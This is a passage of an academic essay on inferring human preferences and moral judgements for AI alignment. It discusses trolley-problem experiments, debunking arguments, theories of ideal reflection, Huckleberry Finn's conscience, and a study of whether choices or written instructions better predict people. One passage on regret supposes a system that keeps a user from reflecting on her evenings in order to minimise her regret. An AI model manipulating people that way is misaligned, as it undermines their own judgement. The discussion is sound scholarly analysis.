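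The objection seems strongest where people have no aim beyond the choice itself, as with cake and fruit, and weakest where they clearly have one, as with energy bills. If the video user wants to be rested on weekdays, late nights can frustrate that aim, and a designer can reasonably call some of them mistakes. If she just feels differently about videos on Sundays, neither feeling is an error for the designer to correct.

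### What a correction can throw away

A designer who corrects for mistakes also risks discarding feedback that should be kept. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, worry that correcting for behavioural effects can remove real information from human feedback, or remove feedback that is merely inconvenient.

An example they use for another purpose shows how the information can disappear. Suppose 23 people rank three answers from a chatbot. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). A designer who saw only the pooled comparisons would find that the majority preferences form a circle, and might blame careless raters. But each person's ranking is consistent, and the circle comes from disagreement between them.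 Cleaning it up as noise hides that disagreement. It also makes a choice on the group's behalf, since three well-known voting methods applied to these rankings produce three different orders, each with a different winner.

Inconvenient feedback is easy to mistake for error because there is nearly always a bias to blame. Suppose raters give long answers lower scores towards the end of a shift. A company that likes long answers could blame fatigue and give those scores less weight. The raters may well be tired, but so are many chatbot users, and the raters' scores may accurately reflect what a long answer is like to read at the end of the day. Similarly, a video platform that earns money from watch time can dismiss the Sunday remark as a wish to sound respectable, and one that wants to advertise its concern for users' health can dismiss the 24 nights as weakness. Either explanation might be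 true. Designers can partly guard against this bias of their own by deciding what to exclude before they know which way it will move the result, and by keeping the excluded data so that anyone who disagrees can restore them.

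## Deciding whether a moral intuition is an error or a value

People who rate a chatbot's answers, or say how a self-driving car should behave in an emergency, give the designer moral judgements as well as preferences. Many of these judgements are *moral intuitions*, which come to mind without conscious reasoning. The same intuition can look like a bias to one person and a moral insight to another. The designer has to decide which it is, because a system should correct for a bias and respect an insight.

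The standard example is a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. Both acts kill one person and save five, so either something other than the number of deaths matters, or people are wrong about at least one of the cases.

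### What physical force does to people's judgements

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) compared four ways of killing the man on the footbridge. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and each person read one version. In all four, a bystander called Joe can save five workmen by sending a sixth, who wears a heavy backpack, into the trolley's path. The approval rates come from Greene's *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he describes as a work in progress.

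| What Joe does | Touches the man | Stands near him | Uses his own strength | Participants who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch beside him | No | Yes | No | 59% |
| Opens the trap door with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Touch and distance made no significant difference to approval. Approval did differ between the pole and the nearby switch, which differ in what Greene and colleagues call *personal force*. An agent uses personal force when their own muscles produce the force that directly acts on the victim. Shooting someone doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet.

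Some participants might have rejected pushing because they doubted that a man and his backpack could stop a trolley, so the experimenters asked everyone how likely Joe's plan was to work in real life. The effect of personal force remained after they adjusted for the answers. But people gave these estimates after judging Joe, and may have chosen them to fit their judgements.

A second experiment suggests that the effect extends beyond trolley cases. Ninety-one volunteers read about a speedboat that can reach five drowning swimmers only if it loses a passenger, who can't swim. They rated the act on a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible. The average rating was 2.28 for pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off the back.

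But personal force doesn't always lower approval. In another version, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in his way. Participants judged it worse if Joe deliberately pushed the man aside than if he knocked him off while running past, although the man died in both cases. Greene and colleagues then reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study and found a similar pattern. When the agent harmed someone as a means to an end, the average rating was 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it. When the harm was a side effect, the averages were 4.53 and 4.25, a difference that could be due to chance. So people object to personal force when the agent uses it to harm someone on purpose, rather than to the force itself, and many moral theories hold that purpose matters.

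### Two learners that disagree about Joe

Suppose a designer fits a noisily rational model to the answers about the pole and the nearby switch, treating them as coming from one person. The switch's 59% approval implies a value of ln(59/41), or about 0.36, and the pole's 33% implies ln(33/67), or about −0.71. Personal force therefore lowers the value by 1.07. One learner treats this drop as a bias in people's judgement, while another treats it as evidence that people value avoiding personal force.

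| | Personal force as a bias | Personal force as a value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of using the trap door | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Value of pushing with the pole | 0.36 | −0.71 |
| Predicted approval of pushing | 33% | 33% |
| Advice if Joe can only push | Push | Don't push |
| Advice if Joe can do either | Either will do | Use the trap door |

The two learners make the same predictions, so collecting more answers of this kind would not help the designer choose between them. If he chooses the second, he also has to decide how far the value extends. For example, a robot arm has no muscles, and the experiments don't show whether people would object if it pushed the man.

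### Explaining an intuition away

A *debunking argument* gives a reason to discount a belief by explaining where it came from. Greene argues as follows:

1. Personal force strongly influences people's judgements about trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in these cases.
3. Therefore people's judgements respond to something morally irrelevant, and are at least somewhat unreliable.

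The philosopher Peter Singer gave an evolutionary version of this argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could kill each other only at close quarters, so we evolved strong emotional responses to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by pulling a switch. Singer argues that we should discount our aversion to pushing the man, because whether our ancestors could have killed someone in a certain way has no bearing on whether it is right to do so now.

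The first step of Singer's argument is harder to test, and Greene no longer relies on this kind of explanation. He once suggested that people have an innate aversion to causing harm in person, but in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) he attributes it mainly to learning. The argument can still hold after this change, because people can also learn to respond to the wrong thing.

Selim Berker, a philosopher whom Greene answers in his notes, objects to the second step. No experiment can show that personal force is morally irrelevant, so Greene has to rely on a moral intuition of his own. Someone who thinks that personal force does matter can accept every experimental result and reject the conclusion. Berker infers that Greene's argument does not depend on the neuroscience he cites.

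Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but maintains that the science is still useful. He compares it to research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. We can conclude that some of these decisions are unfair only if we also believe that juries should ignore race, but without the research we might not know there was a problem. He adds that nearly everybody, whatever their moral theory, agrees that personal force is irrelevant in itself, so the premise does not beg the question.

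This is a good answer to Berker, but it doesn't give a designer a way to determine whether personal force should affect people's moral judgements. An algorithm can discover from their answers only that it does. The comparison with juries is also weaker than it looks. Most people who learned that race had swayed their verdict would want to change it, but according to Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, most people who have studied trolley cases for years still sense that pushing is much worse than pulling the switch. Someone who feels this and also agrees that muscles are morally irrelevant has two conflicting intuitions, and the second step favours the general one.

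Even if the designer accepts that step, he still has to decide which judgement to correct, as with the two valuations of the coffee mug. People may judge pushing the man too harshly or using the trap door too leniently.

Greene acknowledges that the experiment shows only that something has gone wrong. He uses his *dual-process theory* to explain what. According to this theory, judgements against pushing come from automatic emotional responses, and judgements in favour come from conscious reasoning about the number of lives. People who favour saving more lives can always explain why, but people who treat the two trolley cases differently often can't. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion are more likely to approve of pushing, as are people who have just done tricky maths problems that teach them to distrust their first answer.

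### Whether the same argument works against counting lives

A critic can object that evolution presumably shaped our concern for survival and suffering too. If an evolutionary origin discredits one intuition, it seems to discredit the belief that we should save the larger number as well. Singer replies that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one doesn't appear to be a product of our evolutionary past, and that we can reach it by reasoning.

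Greene replies more narrowly that personal force cannot distort the reasoning of someone who only counts deaths, because that person reaches the same answer however the agent kills. He grants that this reasoning still rests on basic value judgements, such as that happiness is good, but points out that these concern broad goals and are not automatic reactions to particular kinds of act.

That answers one objection to counting lives, but it doesn't show that the number of lives is all that matters. In his notes, Greene concedes that our intuitions could be generally right but imperfect, and that reasoning about consequences could be completely wrong.

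Some of the evidence can also support a debunking argument against pushing. Railton cites research in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on a psychopathy scale and lower on an altruism scale, and another study in which approval of pushing rose with people's blood alcohol level. He suggests that the patients with brain damage approve more often because they have trouble imagining what other people feel. A critic could then argue that we should discount approval of pushing because it comes from a lack of empathy, which doesn't help anyone see what matters.

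This argument is no better than Greene's, and its first step is probably weaker. A correlation with psychopathy doesn't show that everyone who would push is callous, and many people approve of pushing for the reason they give, that more people would live. But a designer who accepted debunking arguments whenever their second step sounded plausible could end up discounting both answers.

### Intuition as a learned skill

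Philosophers who put more trust in intuitions often compare them to expertise. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, describe a novice nurse looking after a premature baby who seemed stable. An experienced colleague thought that the baby "just looked funny", noticed the baby's mottled skin and rounded belly, and called a doctor. The baby had early sepsis and would probably have died without immediate treatment. The colleague had learned these signs from earlier cases, but may not have been able to state a rule.

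Emotion can be part of such learning. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks, some of which pay large prizes but lose money overall. Their skin responses show an aversion to the bad decks before they consciously decide to avoid them. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, don't show this response and keep choosing the bad decks, some even after they realise they are losing money. Allman and Woodward argue that moral intuitions draw on the same kind of learning about our social world, so emotion can improve a moral judgement as well as distort it. They reject both a general defence and a general condemnation of intuition.

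Railton thinks that trolley intuitions may reflect a rich learned model of people and situations, and that personal force is too simple an explanation for them. He polled his ethics students on new cases. In *Beckon*, someone beckons a man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. In *Wave*, someone waves five workers off the track, knowing that another worker will see the gesture and step in front of the trolley. In *Bus*, a suicide bomber is about to board, and a passenger pushes a man who is getting off into him, which kills both men and saves five people. Railton also asked whether learning that a friend had done these things would make the students trust the friend more or less.

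| Case | Should do it | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

Personal force doesn't explain these answers. The agent uses it in *Bus*, where most students approved, but not in *Beckon*, where most didn't. The man in *Beckon* dies as a means of stopping the trolley, but that isn't enough to explain the answers either. In another case, the trolley goes onto a loop of track and hits a man whose body stops it, so he also dies as a means, and 90% of the students approved.

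Railton suggests that students are imagining the whole scene, including what sort of person could do such a thing. Pushing or beckoning a man to his death seems callous, so they trust her less, even though about four in ten think that she should do it. If he is right, there is a third way to read the aversion to pushing: people may be judging the agent's character fairly accurately and letting that judgement affect their view of the act. A learner built on this reading would not treat personal force as bad in itself. It could rate a single push to save five lives as acceptable and still rate a person or a machine lower for being ready to push people off bridges.

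The polls are informal, as Railton says. Each had between 33 and 45 students, who saw the class results on a screen after they voted. The 58% who rejected beckoning were a majority of 22 to 16, which could easily be chance. The contrast with *Wave* is too large to dismiss as chance. *Bus* differs from the footbridge case in many ways, so it's hard to say which difference changed the students' minds.

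### What the intuition learned from

Greene agrees with Railton that intuitions are learned and can be intelligent, but he argues that good intuitions require good data and a good trainer. Good data means experience of cases like those where we will rely on the intuitions, and a good trainer means feedback that matches our values.

Greene thinks that the footbridge case fails the test of good data. We have all learned that violence against innocent people hurts them and gets the attacker into trouble, but in this imagined case the violent act is certain to have the best possible result. He compares our reaction to that of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If experimenters feed the rat until it wants no more and put it back in the cage, it may go on pressing, because it has come to value the pressing itself. Public controversies fail the test of good training, because our own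 group tends to reward us for agreeing with it. Greene concludes that intuitions serve us fairly well in everyday life but poorly in strange hypothetical cases and disputes between groups.

The sense that pushing is worse has survived years of thinking about trolleys, but its persistence doesn't favour either side. Railton points out that such habits fade when they stop being useful. Someone whose cellar light stays broken for weeks will eventually stop flipping the switch on the way down. But reading about a push that saves five people is very different from seeing one happen, and hardly anyone has had the experience that would retrain their intuition.

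The comparison with the nurse has a more serious weakness. Tests later showed her which babies were ill, so she could find out when she had been wrong. Nobody has such a test for moral intuitions. To check that people's moral training matched their values, a designer would need to know those values already.

He can check the training data more easily, because he can ask whether people have experience of a type of case without first deciding what they should do in it. He could reasonably trust most people's intuitions about breaking a promise to a friend, and give less weight to their first reactions to a car programmed in advance to choose whom to hit. He still wouldn't know what to use in place of those reactions. Greene would estimate the consequences, but that settles the matter only for someone who already thinks the right choice is the one with the best consequences.

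### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers' judgements about trolley cases depend partly on the order in which they see the cases, so a designer can't assume those judgements are stable, even though philosophers have thought about such cases more than most people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

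*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) describes an experiment that made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had a settled opinion about it before the experiment.

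These results support a better debunking argument than the one about personal force, because nobody thinks that the order in which we read two cases affects what is right. But they don't show which judgement is correct. If people judge pulling the switch more harshly after reading about the push, the push may have distorted their view, or it may have reminded them that pulling the switch also kills someone. A designer can show the cases in random order and average the results, but the average will be right only if the errors cancel out.

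The effect on principles is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct intuitions about cases by appealing to more general judgements. The judgement that personal force is irrelevant is one of these, and it might shift in the same way.

### Filtering intuitions for an AI system

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose aligning AI systems with a limited set of reliable intuitions. They think personal preferences are often irrational and hard to combine, while a list of principles chosen by experts may ignore what the public believes. They would instead use psychological experiments to collect moral judgements that people make automatically and confidently. Researchers would then filter these to reduce cognitive and social biases, and people would have to justify the remaining judgements to one another. If reasonable people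 still disagreed, the conflict would go to public debate and a political decision.

Many people quickly and confidently reject pushing the man, so their intuition meets the definition. Whether it is kept depends on the filter. Cecchini and colleagues call a method reliable to the extent that it leads to beneficial AI, meaning AI that contributes to human flourishing, including health, happiness and social well-being. They also require the method to respect pluralism and human rights, as liberal democracy does.

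These standards largely decide the footbridge case before anyone collects an intuition. If flourishing mainly means that more people live, the aversion to pushing hinders it and looks like a bias. If flourishing includes being able to trust those around us, Railton's polls suggest that the aversion may be worth keeping. If the man has a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, respect for human rights protects him whatever the effect on flourishing. The filter therefore needs the same kind of moral premise as the second step of a debunking argument. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a definition of beneficial AI for the sake of discussion, and that only the long-term effects on society could ultimately show whether a method was reliable. But a designer who reads that an intuition is "reliable" could easily mistake this for a purely psychological finding.

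Railton's polls of his students about self-driving cars show how much can depend on what the filter treats as a bias. 82% said a car should swerve away from five pedestrians and kill one on a side path, but only 38% said it should swerve if it would hit a wall and kill its rider instead. At the next class he asked whose point of view they had taken, and 66% said they had imagined themselves in the car. After seeing that result, 57% were willing to sacrifice the rider, and a week later 63% were.

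A researcher who regards the first answers as self-interested would keep the later ones. Another might suspect that respondents guessed from the question about viewpoints which answer Railton wanted, and keep the first answers. Deciding whom to survey involves the same choice. A carmaker that asks only its own customers will probably hear from people who picture themselves inside the car.

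## Defining and eliciting reflective judgement

Railton's students gave one answer about self-driving cars before he asked about their point of view and a different one afterwards. A researcher who wants to know what the students think on reflection has to decide which answer to use. The video platform has the same problem with its user's weekly remark.

Her considered judgement may depend on when and how the platform asks for it. On a Sunday afternoon, when she is rested, she might say she wishes she had stopped watching. On Friday night, after a dull week at work, she might say the videos were the best part of it. Seeing a chart of her sleep would probably increase her regret, while seeing a list of the clips that made her laugh would probably reduce it. After an hour's thought she may decide she has been too hard on herself, and after another hour that she was making excuses. She may tell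 her doctor one thing and the friend who sends her clips another. Her conclusion may also depend on whether she first considers how much sleep she needs or what she enjoys, just as philosophers endorsed different principles depending on the order in which they read trolley cases.

So the designer has to specify how much the person knows, how long she thinks, what mood she is in, where she starts and who asks her. Her policy includes her answers under all these conditions, and nothing in it shows which answers should count. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose, though mostly to explain what is just or what is good for a person.

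### Theories of ideal reflection

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) begins with desires about desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for a wish about which desire should lead to action. He identifies the addict with this wish, so when the addict gives in, the craving acts on him like an outside force. Another addict may have the same craving and be glad of it. A designer who followed Frankfurt would ask the video user whether she wants her enjoyment of the clips to determine how her evenings end.

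But she may also wish that she worried less about sleep, which is a desire about her desire to stop. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt has to explain why it should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of desires about desires by committing herself decisively to one of them. He did not require her to be calm or well informed when she does so, although people can make decisive commitments in very bad moods.

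John Rawls did set such conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He begins with *considered judgements*, excluding those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that fit these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker. They reach *reflective equilibrium* when their principles and judgements agree. A more demanding version also requires them to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The video user might start from the principle that she shouldn't waste her evenings, notice that a late night of cards with friends doesn't seem wasted, and conclude that what bothers her is watching alone.

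Rawls designed this method for questions of justice, where people can sometimes set their own interests aside. The user can't do that when deciding how to spend her own evening. The result also depends on the judgements she starts with, and Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same principles.

Richard Brandt specified more of the conditions than anyone else discussed here. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he counts a desire as rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person pictures the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moment. The facts are those that the science and public evidence of the day support. Nobody may influence her through prestige, praise and blame, rewards, or an artificially induced mood. At minute thirty, night after night, the video user would have to picture the next morning's tiredness and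 see whether she still wanted the next clip. If the desire survived, Brandt would call it rational, however much she disliked having it.

On Railton's own account, in *Facts and Values* (1986), what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. It matters that the informed self is advising the actual self, because full information changes what someone needs. A person who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but would want her uninformed self to buy one.

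David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be this adviser. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like to live, but what some lives are like depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. Somebody who remembers living in a dozen cities can't experience village life as a person who has never left the village does. If she samples the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, we have little reason to trust her judgement after such a shock. Sobel adds that she might regard her actual life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and want it to end.

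Connie Rosati makes a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The traits that let someone appreciate one kind of life can prevent her from appreciating another. A person who had changed enough to appreciate every kind might be so unlike her original self that the original self would have no reason to take her advice.

Both objections are strongest against full information. A platform can show the user her sleep record without making her a different person. But its designer then has to decide which facts to show her and when to stop, and full information was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that decision.

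Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a version for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a future superintelligent system to predict what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together. The system would act where these predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky says a prediction can be a poor guide if it is very uncertain, contains contradictions, or is so far from what the person now thinks that she could hardly accept it even with an explanation.

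| Theory | Settings it fixes | Settings it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's second-order volitions | The question, which is what desire the person wants to act on | Information, time, mood and who asks |
| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | Calm, confidence, no personal stake, and a comparison with principles | Starting judgements, time, and whether people agree at the end |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Available facts, vivid repetition, and no pressure or induced moods | The number of repetitions and the order of the facts |
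| Railton's informed adviser | Full information, sound reasoning, and advice for the actual person | The order of learning, and how far it changes her character |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | More knowledge, faster thought, closeness to one's own ideals, and a longer shared upbringing | How much of each change to make, and in what order |

Yudkowsky's interest in agreement suggests that the platform could ask the user at different times, with different facts in front of her, and check whether her answers match. If she always regrets the late nights, the designer does not need to choose between those ways of asking, though they may all share the same defect.

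### Huckleberry Finn's better judgement

In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck is a white boy from slave-owning Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near a free state, Huck's conscience torments him, because helping Jim escape seems to him like stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He resolves to turn Jim in, and at once feels happy and relieved. But when two slave hunters ask him about the man on the raft, he can't bring himself to tell the truth, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong out of weakness.

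Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Only his feeling for Jim holds him back. It makes him hesitate and feel sick, but he never has an argument for protecting Jim. A learner that treated considered judgement as the truth about what people want would therefore count Huck's lie to protect Jim as a lapse, like staying up late watching videos, and a system that acted on that conclusion would help Huck betray his friend.

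The theories of ideal reflection differ on whether Huck would still judge that he should turn Jim in. On Frankfurt's account, Huck's feeling for Jim resembles the unwilling addict's craving, because he wishes it did not move him. Rawls's conditions don't clearly exclude his judgement either, since he has nothing to gain from it and feels calm and certain once he has made it. If he had to weigh the case against slavery, or picture Jim's life on a plantation as vividly as Brandt requires, he would probably change his mind. Yudkowsky's conditions conflict with one another. Knowing more might lead Huck to reject slavery, but becoming the person he wishes he were would give him the nerve to turn Jim in. The effect of growing up further together would depend on whether he grew up with Jim or with Miss Watson's neighbours.

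A defender of reflection can say that Huck reasoned badly from false premises, and that better reflection would have corrected him. This reply protects the ideal theories, but a designer has to work with the reflection people can actually give. It also depends on our knowing that slavery is wrong. A designer who shared the opinions of Huck's town would have found Huck's resolution sound and his lie an obvious failure of self-control.

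Bennett recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies, but without giving those sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". He thinks a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor, for example, should hand the child over despite her pity.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that Huck's reluctance is more than soft-heartedness. In her reading, weeks of talking to Jim have given Huck evidence that Jim is a person like himself, and he responds to this evidence without ever thinking about it. She calls this *inverse akrasia*, which is doing the right thing against one's own best judgement. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he protects Jim for the same reason that makes it right to do so, which is that Jim is a person. She contrasts him with Ron, an extremist who refrains from killing Tamara only because she is Jewish and he believes it is wrong to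 kill Jews but not other people. Ron follows his conscience and does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, uses Huck Finn as a counterexample to two common claims: that acting against one's best judgement is irrational, and that people are not morally responsible for acting on motives they wish they did not have. A blog post, *Rational Akrasia* (2009), adds that the first claim fails whenever the best judgement is itself irrational.

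This can happen without any moral crisis. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), Arpaly describes Emily, who firmly believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. The things that make her restless and unhappy there are good reasons to leave, and one day she quits on impulse while still believing that she ought to stay. The video user could be in Emily's position if the late nights are her only relief from an exhausting week. They would then be a sensible response to her needs, even though she has only learned to call them a weakness.

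Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, warns against trusting Huck's feelings too much. Near the end of the novel, Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue from a locked cabin into a three-week game. Jim damages his teeth on a piece of metal they have hidden in his food, and rats bite him at night. Huck goes along with this and shows no concern. Even on the raft, he sympathises with the stranger who owns Jim's children but not with the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's bad principles have shaped his sympathies too deeply for them to serve as a check on those principles, and that he needed more conscious deliberation. He had the ideas he needed for this, because abolitionists were active just across the river and he knew roughly what they wanted.

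Clarke also questions whether Huck has recognised Jim as a person. Huck may only have sensed that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves, and either explanation accounts equally well for his lie to the slave hunters. This is the problem of decomposition again, because we can't tell which motive he acted on even if we know everything he did and said in that scene.

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton sets the later chapters aside because they seem to abandon any careful portrait of Huck's mind. He argues that Huck already experiences his feeling for Jim as moral, and he cites a note for an 1895 lecture tour in which Twain wrote that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Twain had felt this conflict himself at ten, when he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. He believed that the man had a right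 to do it, yet he felt that it was somehow wrong and could not have explained why.

On Holton's reading, Huck has moral evidence in Jim's favour but can't turn it into an argument, so his deliberation leaves it out. I think this reading of the case is the most useful one for a designer, because people reflect largely in words, and a considered judgement can go wrong by omitting what they know but can't say. Clarke's evidence shows that a designer can't fix this simply by trusting impulse instead.

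### Taking regret at its word

A designer might still accept people's regret as accurate in ordinary cases. Armstrong uses a small example to examine what this assumption would achieve. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or a phone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone.

Let a be how much more she wants the sword than the phone. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is worth b to her in itself, with c added if she has the sword and d added if she has the phone. All four numbers can be negative. Armstrong considers only a planner that always chooses the best option and one that always chooses the worst. The rational planner produces her behaviour if

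b + c ≥ 0 ≥ b + d

and the anti-rational planner produces it if both inequalities are reversed. Neither condition contains a, because she doesn't choose her gift. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with four kinds of pair.

| Planner | Gift she wants | What she wants to say | Result | If her regret is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | She tells the truth | Survives |
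| Rational | Phone | A lie | She lies successfully | Excluded |
| Anti-rational | Sword | A lie | She tries to lie and fails | Survives |
| Anti-rational | Phone | The truth | She tries to tell the truth and fails | Excluded |

If we assume her regret is accurate, we can tell what she wants, except when a = 0 and she doesn't care. We still can't tell whether she is rational, because a hopeless liar who wants the sword would say the same things as an honest person who wants it.

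Armstrong then lets her influence which gift she gets. Suppose she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it. If she were anti-rational about everything, her efforts would mean she wanted the phone, which the assumption rules out. She could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking. But a planner that works one way for gifts and the opposite way for speech takes longer to describe, and the more often she behaves consistently, the more contrived it looks. Simplicity alone could not separate a person's preferences from their opposites, but it starts to help once the designer assumes that her regret is accurate.

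The assumption is often false. If the phone came from a formal great-aunt who is standing in front of her, she will say she loves it even if she doesn't. The designer can limit the assumption to private remarks, then exclude remarks to close friends who dislike phones, and so on. Each exception makes the assumption more complicated, which makes it harder to dismiss a complicated planner as contrived.

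He also has to know what the regret is about. Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions* that someone who regrets an outcome may have chosen well and been unlucky, and that only regret about the choice itself suggests an error. If a car alarm woke the video user at four in the morning, her wish that she had gone to bed earlier doesn't show that staying up was a mistake. Armstrong adds that a system that gave regret too much weight would become a regret-minimiser. Such a system could succeed by keeping her from thinking about her evenings.

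### Checking statements with more statements

Somebody who misleads others about what she wants may also mislead them about whether she was being truthful, so the platform may not learn which of the user's statements to believe by asking whether she meant her Sunday remark. It could instead train a model on a large set of statements that people have labelled as sincere or insincere, but Armstrong objects that such a set is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If other people do the labelling, the designer is using their biases to assess the user's.

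Suppose the designer is 70% confident that the user is honest on Sundays and 30% confident that she is only being polite. He asks whether she meant what she said. An honest user always says yes. If a polite one says yes nine times in ten, then a yes raises his confidence only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.27), or about 72%. He also needs evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, and if he gets it by asking polite people how they answer such questions, their replies may also be merely polite.

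The same regress threatens Frankfurt's account, and it can also end with a decision to trust some level. Looking for bodily signs of regret would not avoid this decision, because somebody has to label the examples. Armstrong suggests training a system to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it learns from their statements. He grants that this training also consists of human answers, but suspects it would lead to fewer absurd results than letting the system form its own categories. That is plausible, since people can often recognise shame or pride in others when they can't explain it, but he doesn't test it.

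The designer can make the decision less arbitrary by choosing conditions for ideal reflection that he has independent reasons to trust. For example, if the platform earns more when people watch more, a stranger with no stake in the answer is better placed to ask the question than the platform is. These conditions then provide a basis for the decision that another round of questions could not provide.

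### Choices against written instructions

Experimenters can at least measure whether people's words or their choices are the better guide to what they later do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) analysed results from 267 American adults recruited online. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made their own choices from 13 new pairs, some easy, some hard, and some designed to produce patterns like the Allais paradox. A subject's bonus could depend on any of these tasks, so careless instructions could cost them money.

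The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each subject's later choices from their earlier ones and, separately, from the instructions. Ellis and Huang also tried several other sources of information.

| Basis for the prediction | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
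| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and Claude could already predict 65% of the choices without knowing anything about the person. Two choices from the hard pairs or the Allais-type pairs were enough to match the written instructions. Results also varied across subjects. Past choices predicted better for 46% of them, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two were equally good for the rest.

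Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. The subjects' instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. Subjects wrote more often about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, whereas Claude wrote about "expected value". The gap between the two predictions tended to be smaller when a subject's text was more like Claude's.

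This shows that text can capture the information in the choices. It is weaker evidence that the subjects had the same information in mind and couldn't express it. Claude wrote its instructions from the choices, so they unsurprisingly predicted further choices almost as well as the choices did. A subject who wrote "always take the safe option" may have described her habits badly, or she may have accurately described a rule that she wanted to follow and later broke.

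The results for Allais-type choices can be read in the same two ways. Subjects who showed none of these patterns were about equally predictable from their instructions and from their choices. For each additional pattern, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower when predicting from instructions, but only 2.6 points lower when predicting from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who show more of these patterns have more complex preferences, which they can express by choosing without having to describe them. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, many people changed choices of this kind once they saw the rule they had broken. Subjects may therefore have been willing to change some of the choices that their instructions failed to predict.

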